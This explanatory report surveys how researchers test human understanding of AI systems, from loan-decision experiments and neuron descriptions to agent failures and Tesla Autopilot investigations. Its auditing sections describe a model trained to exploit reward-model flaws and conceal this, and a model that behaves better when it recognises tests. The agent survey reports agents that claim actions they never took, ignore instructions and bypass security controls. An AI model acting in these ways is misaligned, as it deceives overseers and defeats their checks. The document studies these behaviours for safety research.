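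Hullman distinguishes three values that researchers can calculate or measure:

- The theoretic value is how much an ideal decision-maker gains from the details of each case, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. It sets a limit on how much an explanation can help by drawing out those details.
- The potential complementary value is how much those details would add for an ideal decision-maker who already has people's own judgements. It is small if people already use most of what is in front of them.
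- The behavioural value is how much real people improve in a randomised experiment when they receive the explanation.

Suppose the bank's loan officers used to follow the model every time. An attribution chart now leads them to check six of the 12 self-employed applicants, and they find four errors. The checks cost $1,200 and the remaining errors cost $6,000, for a total saving of $2,800. If being self-employed is the only useful warning sign in the applications, the most they could have saved is $5,600, so the chart produced half of the possible benefit. Now suppose the model made only one error in 100 applications. Nobody could save more than $1,000, and an experiment that found no benefit would provide very little evidence about the chart.

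This approach works only if the payoffs include everything that matters. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI adviser that correctly predicts a student will regret studying physics because the department treats women badly. The explanation might make her enrol in protest. Her decision would be worse as measured by regret, but she might care more about fighting the mistreatment than avoiding regret. Hullman agreed that explanations can have value when researchers have misdescribed the decision. Similarly, April may want to know why she was rejected even if she can't change the outcome.

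### Why people may not benefit from what they know

A person may be able to tell that an output is wrong without being able to produce a better one. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Even if they had known exactly which questions those were and had answered them all themselves, they would still have got nearly two-thirds wrong. The lessons about GPT-3.5's errors seemed to help people anticipate its failures but not to improve team accuracy, possibly for the same reason.

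Checking also takes time and attention, which experiments seldom account for. Shi and colleagues found that people with help sometimes took much longer without becoming more accurate. A loan officer with 100 applications to process by the evening may be right to accept a few errors that a researcher with one application would catch. Whether this is overreliance or a sensible use of time depends on how serious the errors are.

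Finally, people may judge a system correctly and still defer to it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 128 students discussed questions with an AI assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. They received no feedback on their answers. Their opinions of the assistant varied somewhat with how helpful it was, but how much they relied on it did not. These were opinions of the assistant in general, so they don't show that students knew which answers were wrong. But a researcher who had collected only the opinions would have overestimated how well the students were protected against bad advice. Students who had been more confident in their first answers were harder to persuade.

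That suggests asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to answer first. This effect would also explain why visible weights did no harm in the third apartment experiment, where people had already estimated every price themselves. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people the evidence a model has found but not its conclusion.

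Telling people how likely each output is to be wrong can also help. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with AI advice, and found that well-calibrated confidence scores raised the accuracy of their decisions by 20%.

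## Tests of specialists who study language models

The loan officers and students in these experiments saw only what the researchers put on their screens. Developers and some auditors can also read the numbers inside a language model, search its training data and run thousands of trials. These specialists can still think they understand a model when they don't, so researchers have devised tasks to test their claims too.

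### Predicting when a neuron is active

A language model is a neural network, which consists of small units called neurons. As the model processes a text, each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every word or part of a word. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside models, try to describe what makes each neuron's activation high, such as the names of countries.

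Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a way to test such descriptions, known as simulation scoring. It has three steps:

1. One language model, the explainer, sees passages of text along with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Another model, the simulator, sees the description and some text, but no activations, and predicts the activation for each word.
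3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a:

score = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ).

Here cov measures how much the two rise and fall together, and each σ measures how much one of them varies. A perfect description scores 1, and one that doesn't help the simulator scores about 0.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary, most of these neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

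A high score can also be misleading. During the project, Leo Gao noticed that many descriptions were too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If a 1,000-word text contains "stop" 20 times, including five times after "don't" and five after "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" is wrong about half of those 20 cases but scores 0.70. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" misses half of the unit's activity and scores 0.71.

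The two faults look equally serious in this text. But if the researchers mostly use passages in which the unit is active, "stop" might appear only 12 times, 10 of them after "don't" or "won't". The broad description would then score 0.91, while the narrow one would still score 0.71. A fair test therefore needs plenty of text where a careless reader would wrongly expect the unit to be active.

Even an accurate description covers only what makes a neuron active, not what the neuron does. According to OpenAI's summary, a neuron active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or might help count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested whether neurons were active on all the texts that fitted GPT-4's descriptions and no others, and whether changing a neuron's activation affected how the model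 handled the concept described. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

Low scores are hard to interpret because they may result from the neuron or from the method. A neuron might respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing that a short sentence can't capture. Nick Cammarata, whose idea started the 2023 project, now argues that the low scores were mostly due to the tools. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that Cammarata examined a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata's company, Goodfire, also reports that automated descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters,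 2026) welcomes this work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

### Predicting a model from its own explanations

Specialists can also ask a language model to explain its answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tests whether such explanations help a reader predict the model's other answers, a property it calls counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is reasonable, and it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly. But GPT-4 wrote that pork belly is not hard to find there.

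Language models wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation. The researchers calculated both precision and generality. Precision is the share of questions for which the model gave the answer that the explanation implied. Generality is higher when the questions an explanation covers are more varied. An explanation can be general and still mislead, and the two measures were almost unrelated.

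In one of the two tasks, the models answered yes-or-no questions that required several facts, and people did the predicting. In the other, the models chose the better of two replies to a post, and GPT-4 did the predicting.

| Precision | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, reasoning written before the answer | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions, explanation written after the answer | 76.8% | 83.9% |
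| Choice of reply, reasoning written before the answer | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| Choice of reply, explanation written after the answer | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The researchers expected reasoning written before an answer to reveal more than an explanation added afterwards, but they found no clear difference. This matters to auditors who read a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did.

Readers might have come close to the 80% or so for yes-or-no questions just by knowing the facts, since the models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. The study didn't test this, but explanations did improve people's predictions in Hong and Roth's later experiment. The 2023 test could at least detect very bad explanations. When the researchers made models argue for an answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

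People also rated how factually correct and coherent the explanations were. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.012 with precision, so highly rated explanations were hardly any better at helping people predict the model's behavior. The researchers warn that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more useful for prediction.

The true link could be somewhat stronger than 0.012. Only about six in ten of the related questions had an implied answer, so each explanation's precision was based on about six predictions. With so few, chance typically shifts a precision of 80% by about 16 percentage points, which would hide a modest link. But Hase and Bansal's participants couldn't tell which explanations would help them either, so high ratings are poor evidence that an explanation is predictive.

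### Finding a planted objective

Both of these tests give the reader a description and ask for a prediction. An auditor usually has no description and has to discover what is wrong with a model. To test this, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

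The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's replies during training and so shape its behaviour. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the developers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for replies that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. They left out a few flaws to see whether the model would exploit those too.

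Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each corresponds to a single concept.

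This is a demanding test of understanding because nobody could guess from general knowledge that a model adds chocolate to recipes to get a higher score from a reward model. Listing the model's odd behaviors would also not show what connected them. A team that found the objective could predict that the model would exploit other reward model flaws described in its training data, which is a form of failure anticipation.

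The result is weaker evidence about which kind of access auditors need, because the fourth team lacked both the internals and the training data and consisted of different people. The data also contained documents that described the flaws outright, and a developer whose model picks up an unwanted objective by accident may have no such documents. Since every team investigated a model with a planted objective, the exercise couldn't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often auditors would "find" such an objective in a normal model. The hit rate means little without it, as with Ben's flags.

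Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. One technique was to have the model continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. With the original model, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the flaws, but with the new one almost none did. The researchers found a feature that was active when the new model exploited many different flaws. In the unaltered Llama, however, it was active mainly on scientific and technical text, so an auditor might have dismissed it. The researchers held no contest between teams and say they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

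More recent tests use more models. Anthropic's AuditBench has 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and is trained not to admit to it when asked. Software agents now do some of the auditing, with new tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to turn activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with this tool did better than agents without it and could succeed without access to the training data.

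### The argument over practical tasks

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to measure their field's progress by success at tasks like these. For years, many of them hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team argued in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should instead judge their work by "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for problems they expect with future models. Examples include finding a planted objective and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

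The team argues mainly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. The researchers could lower the error but didn't know how useful that was. They learned more when they tried the tools on practical problems. For example, they expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. The tools were still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

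They also argue that partial understanding can be enough. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but they still exposed a problem that ordinary testing had missed.

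Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to verify whether a model's behaviour changes because its awareness of the test was suppressed or because of a side effect. It also warns that researchers can over-optimise for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen test and still miss strategic deception.

Leo Gao, who noticed the broad descriptions in 2023, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. People who don't know why such a fix works can't tell when it will fail, while understanding it may give them some warning. Future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them.

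Gao proposes a stricter form of simulation scoring, in which researchers replace a model's real activations with those predicted from the descriptions and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so they use weaker tests, on which he sees progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen large components to explain one simple behaviour. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller components, though in models it trained specially to be easy to interpret.

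One reader replied that full understanding is impossible because no one can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Looking up the relevant detail for each question doesn't solve this, since something hidden elsewhere in the model could make the answer wrong. The reader also asked how Gao's programme would differ from the pragmatic one if he settled for answers that are merely more reliable.

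A later critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to how the proxy tasks determine which research continues. It argues that studying a model's internals takes a lot of work, and the results have to compete with easier methods that use only inputs and outputs. Work that deepens understanding but doesn't outperform those methods is abandoned, so the metric standard displaces the other one.

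Anthropic's team has since become more pragmatic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs reveal less. Another is that developers have to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems. The update still includes basic research on how models think and generalise.

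The two sides disagree less about measurement than the titles of their papers suggest. Google DeepMind accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, and Gao's tests are also predictions. They disagree about whether success with today's models will carry over to later ones, and neither side can yet show whether it will. A task that requires a prediction is better evidence of understanding than one that requires only a result, because people can get a result by trial and error.

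### Machine readers in place of people

Many of these tests use a language model where earlier experiments used a person. Paying people to predict the activations of 307,200 neurons would be impractical, but it is unclear whether a model's success shows what a person would understand.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* measured how often readers drew the same conclusion from an explanation. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when readers agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

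| Agreement between | Yes-or-no questions | Choice of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, and the researchers used it as the only reader for the choice of reply. But people agreed so little on that task that matching them was a low standard. GPT-4 was also predicting its own answers there, which may have given it an advantage. That advantage can't fully explain why GPT-4's explanations scored higher than GPT-3.5's, because they also scored higher on the yes-or-no questions, where people were the readers.

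The choice of machine matters too, as Hong and Roth found, and GPT-3.5 would have been a poor substitute on either task. A very capable machine can also succeed with explanations that are useless to people. For example, a computer could in principle predict every output from a list of the model's weights. Machines also don't forget a rule between the lesson and the test, whereas people did with the decision trees for wine and mushrooms.

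The problem is greatest when the model that writes the text and the model that reads it are trained together, as in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool. The training rewards text that lets the second model reconstruct the activations, but doesn't explicitly reward text that is true or clear to a person. The two models could learn to use a phrase in a way that no human reader would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts read plausibly and became more informative with training, and they checked their main cases with independent methods. An auditor who relies on one of these texts should also check it independently, because it may read well and still be wrong.

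A machine reader can show that a description contains enough information to make a prediction, but finding out whether a developer or an auditor can use that information requires a test with people. Researchers could have a machine score all the descriptions and then give people a sample, including some low-scoring ones in case the machine missed something a person would see.

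## Interviews, usage records and driver assistance

In the tests so far, researchers chose the system and the questions, and most participants never had to use the system again. People who work with AI systems for years have to decide for themselves what is worth finding out, and nobody checks whether their conclusions are correct.

### What experienced professionals want to know

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They included former members of the military, government scientists and independent consultants. All had postgraduate degrees, and most had held more than one role, such as developer and trainer. The interviews averaged 23 minutes. The researchers prepared seven questions, including how someone had explained an AI system to the participant and whether knowing more would ever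 have helped.

They conclude that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. One participant said that users, lawyers and policymakers all want to know about the edge cases, where a system reaches the limits of its data. Another had learned early on that every system was brittle, but not why. A third complained that companies selling AI never wanted to discuss its limitations. The researchers add that trainers should teach users to sense when they are approaching an edge case. For example, someone who knows that translation software struggles with idioms can expect trouble before seeing the translation. The researchers base their conclusion on participants' remarks rather than a count, so it shows that some experienced people want to anticipate failures, but not how many do.

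Only about half of the participants said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Four didn't care or need to know how the system worked. This surprised the researchers, who had expected everyone to want more. One reason is that many participants could ask engineers they trusted, who were a better source than the machine. One participant sat beside the developers because being friendly with them made it easier to ask "a lot of dumb questions". Others changed the inputs to see what happened, or learned from YouTube. A hiring manager who can phone the engineer has little need for software that explains itself, but she depends on the engineer to know where it fails and be willing to tell her.

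When participants did want information, they often wanted a kind that explanation methods don't provide. Most asked how a system works in general, while most methods explain a single output. They also asked about the data more often than about the system's inner workings, because a system trained on the wrong data can't be trusted no matter how it calculates.

Interviews like these show what people want and what they believe they need, but not whether those beliefs are correct. One participant had never fully understood a system but had "worked with it enough to trust it", and the interview couldn't show whether that trust was justified.

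### People who build and sell language models

Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people, including lawyers, designers and product managers, from 10 companies that develop or use language models. They asked about people's daily work and worries before asking about explainability, which gave participants less of a hint that they were supposed to want explanations. Hoffman and colleagues, by contrast, introduced the subject in their consent form by describing AI systems as black boxes.

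| Information | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| How developers designed the model | 53% |
| The system's rationale for an output | 47% |
| The model's limits | 22% |
| How to trace errors and outputs | 9% |
| Guidelines for using the model well | 9% |
| The model's confidence in each output | 2% |

These can't be shares of all 71 people, since one person would be 1.4% and two would be 2.8%. They all fit a group of 45, in which one person is 2%. The paper also reports that 100% of end users wanted to know who had created the model, but only 2% of participants overall mentioned this, so the end users in these figures seem to have been a single person. The table describes people who make and sell language models and contains almost no information about people who rely on them.

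Only one person asked for confidence scores, although well-calibrated scores had improved people's decisions in the experiment with logic puzzles. People can't ask for information they don't know they need, and some of the companies' deployers admitted they didn't know what harm an AI system could cause. One participant believed that making a system transparent would necessarily make it fair. Balayn and colleagues conclude that regulators can't decide what companies must disclose just by asking stakeholders what they want.

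### Failures that draw no complaint

Records of conversations show what users did when an answer was wrong, without relying on people's memory. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. The study found failures in 62,557 of 100,000 randomly sampled English conversations. In 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user reacted to the failure in 12%, and to some problems but not others in the remaining 9%.

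"Failure" here includes false statements, competent answers to questions the user hadn't asked, and conversations that stopped before the user got what they needed. So the study doesn't show that ChatGPT gave false answers in 63% of conversations.

Language models classified the conversations in two steps. First, three models read each conversation and noted which of 63 signals it contained, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Then Claude Opus 4.6 read a summary of those signals, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 made the same decision 94% of the time. When both models judged the conversations directly, they agreed 86% of the time.

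Both models were given the same summary, which makes the higher figure less reassuring. They agreed less about the signals that went into that summary, with agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) of 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.20 for whether it rested on an unstated assumption. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, and nobody could ask the users what they had wanted.

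A user's silence does not prove that they missed the problem. The instructions to the models defined a failure as invisible if the user did not "catch it or react to it", which groups failures the user missed with those they noticed but didn't mention. Someone who asks for a cover letter and gets a poor one may see its faults at once, rewrite it in a word processor and never return to the chat. The record will look the same as that of someone who sends the letter unread. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so wrote nothing after seeing the answer. Counting only the longer conversations lowers the share of failures that were invisible from 79% to 50%.

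A company that monitors its product by looking for complaints would get some sign of trouble in only about a fifth of the failed conversations. Overt reactions were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and many are experts. This fits the experiments in which people needed to know the subject to recognise a wrong answer.

Potts and Sudhof also tested whether their results only reflect older models. They took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

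The first result is good evidence of progress, though Opus was judging its own answers among others and may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make. The second result follows almost entirely from the design, because the users who wrote these messages never saw the new answers and so couldn't complain about them. To find out whether people notice more of a newer model's mistakes, researchers would need new conversations, and ideally they would also ask people afterwards what they thought of the answers.

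### Handing work to agents

People can miss more when they delegate a task to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, such as changing code in several files. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent had done its work in a way the user didn't expect, excluding plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A language model found 6,623 of these delegation failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

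| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |

People tend to post about whatever annoys or surprises them, so the posts show which failures occur but not how common they are. To estimate that, the researchers surveyed 73 people who used agents frequently. Each participant first described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Participants then read short scenarios for five categories each and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Each of the 23 categories had happened to at least one participant. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, although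 none of the 73 had mentioned it at first.

Across the categories, how often people recalled a failure unprompted was unrelated to how often they recognised it in a scenario. This is a problem for interviews that rely on unprompted recall. Hoffman and colleagues asked about times when more knowledge would have helped, and one professional replied that nothing immediately came to mind. A few concrete examples might have helped that person remember.

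Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). They gave the highest severity rating to bypassing a security control, which five of 17 people had experienced.

Respondents rated how easy they thought failures were to notice, but they were not tested on spotting a real one. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, but this comparison is biased because people can't report failures they missed. Someone whose agent had switched off a safety check without their noticing would say it had never happened to them. The survey therefore shows how often people notice each kind of failure, and it probably understates how often failures happen, especially hidden ones.

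Users change their habits after a failure. Their most common longer-term remedy was to give the agent different instructions. One participant now inspects the changes an agent has made instead of trusting its summary. This person may not know which change will be wrong, but knows that the summary can be wrong, which is reason enough to check. Checking can take a lot of time, though, and one Reddit user complained that an agent needed so much supervision that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

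The failures people report have also changed quickly. Over the 18 months, the share in which agents departed from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share in which they ran too long, wasted resources or stopped too early grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions and that people then gave them larger tasks. Someone who learned about agents in early 2025 may now be watching for the wrong kinds of failure.

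### What drivers believe about cruise control

A programmer can inspect an agent's work an hour later, but the driver of a partly automated car may have only seconds to notice and correct a failure. The driver's existing beliefs about the system therefore matter more.

Psychologists began studying these beliefs with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed but slows down to stay a safe distance behind the vehicle in front. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, chose 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. One group read a realistic description that covered every potential failure, the second read an idealised description that mentioned none, and the third read an incorrect description.

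*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on automation in cars, reports how drivers' mental models of the system develop. Drivers who started with an incomplete or incorrect model formed a more accurate one with experience. But the more they had to revise their model, the less they trusted and accepted the system. An idealised description raised trust at first, but trust then fell steadily as drivers met unexpected limitations. The thesis concludes that drivers need information as well as trial and error.

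Drivers also can't learn a system's limits from experience unless they encounter those limits while they are learning. Researchers can ensure this in an experiment. On the road, a driver may go for months without meeting a situation the system can't handle, and each uneventful trip will give the driver reason to think that no such situation exists.

Drivers' mental models seem to matter when the system fails. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared users and non-users of the system, 26 drivers in total. The users' mental models influenced how they reacted to a failure, but their trust in the system did not. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. Still, it suggests that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for asking drivers what they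 think the system can't do.

### Autopilot and the seconds before a crash

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering that keeps the car in its lane. Engineers classify it as a "Level 2" system, which means the driver must supervise it constantly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an early investigation of Autopilot without finding a pattern of safety defects. NHTSA noted at the time that Tesla had begun switching Autopilot off for the rest of a trip if drivers ignored its warnings.

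A later investigation came to a different conclusion. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The regulator set aside 489 of them, for example because there was too little information or another driver was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
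- In 145, the car left the road after losing its grip, for example on a wet surface.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road.

The accidental switch-offs are failures of situation awareness. Turning the wheel cancels the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on, so a driver can easily miss the change. Of 55 of these crashes analyzed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's action.

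For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers more than 150 metres in that time. In 135 crashes where the data showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

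NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of it and what it could do. It blamed the car's design for much of the gap. The name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control, while competitors use words such as "assist". When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering. Competing systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed, which makes it easier for the driver to stay involved.

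The evidence about expectations is indirect, because NHTSA inferred them from the crashes and the design of the cars rather than by questioning the drivers. The data would look much the same whether a driver believed the car would stop for a crossing lorry or knew it might not but was looking at a phone. The first driver needs a better mental model of the car, and the second needs a system that enforces attention. Tesla told owners that the car couldn't drive itself and that they must always be ready to intervene, but this general warning was evidently not enough. Nor were the attention checks, since the drivers had satisfied them before crashing.

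A third possibility is that the driver sees the lorry and waits for the car to brake. The table shows when a hazard became visible, but this driver also has to realise that the car isn't going to respond, which may take several of the available seconds. Someone who knew beforehand that the car handles crossing lorries badly could brake immediately.

### What crash records leave out

Drivers who take over in time don't appear in crash records. Suppose Autopilot fails to react to 1,000 hazards and drivers deal with 990 of them. The records will contain only the other ten, and every driver in them will seem inattentive or misinformed. Avoidable crashes can show that a design is unsafe, but not what proportion of drivers misunderstand it.

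Nobody has a complete count of the crashes either. According to NHTSA, Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or similar device, and airbags go off in 18% of the crashes that police record. Most of the competitors that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so a simple comparison between companies would be misleading. NHTSA therefore gave more weight to the circumstances of each crash than to crash rates.

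In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that misleading safety figures could also encourage drivers to rely too heavily on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which still requires supervision.

It can take time to establish what failed, even in a single crash. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Counting the crash as an Autopilot failure would have been a mistake, although the finding leaves open what the driver thought the car was doing.

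*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports on another fatal crash. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but the details in the company's filing are redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether the driver had time to react.

### Since the recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update meant to make Autopilot's warnings more effective and its operating modes less confusing. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

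An update can be installed without changing how people drive. In April 2024, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that updated cars had by then been involved in at least 20 crashes. These crashes don't show that the update failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. When the regulator's testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The Associated Press (2024) adds that owners could choose whether to accept parts of the remedy and could undo some of it.

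NHTSA is also investigating FSD, which relies on cameras that sun glare and fog can blind. The car is supposed to detect this and warn the driver, but NHTSA was concerned that it had failed to do so properly in nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto quotes the regulator as saying that in several of the crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026, NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3.2 million cars, a step that Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says usually comes before a recall. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

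Drivers can see fog and glare, so they could learn the pattern of this failure, much like Ben's rule about self-employed applicants. But they have to know that fog and glare can impair the cameras and that the warning may not come. Tesla's own analysis suggests that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the crashes. NHTSA planned to check how many cars have the update and whether it improves the warnings. Until drivers know whether it does, they have good reason to take over when visibility drops, without waiting for a warning.

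## When a stakeholder must be able to predict failures

A driver who takes over from the car in fog before any warning sounds has predicted a failure. A hiring manager or an auditor may not need to predict failures, because they have more time and other ways to catch a mistake. Laws and safety procedures rarely make this distinction. They tend to require people to "understand" a system without specifying what those people should be able to do.

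### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for employment and credit assessment, so the Act would cover both April's hiring system and the bank's loan model. A provider (the company that supplies a system) can sometimes argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Providers can't argue this if the system profiles people, and a system that ranks job applicants almost certainly does.

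In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI weakened one of the duties about understanding AI systems and postponed others. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and from the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law.

| Provision | What it requires | Abilities it implies | Status in December 2026 |
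|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Companies support their staff in learning about AI | None in particular | In force, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Providers describe the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Recognising, failure anticipation | Not yet applicable: starts 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
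| Human oversight (Article 14) | Providers enable overseers to understand, monitor and stop the system | Recognising, assessing, intervening, perhaps failure anticipation | Not yet applicable: same dates |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Deployers explain decisions to the people they affect | Explaining (deployer), assessing (affected person) | Uncertain |

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the central provision on oversight, requires providers to enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, overrule it, and stop it safely.

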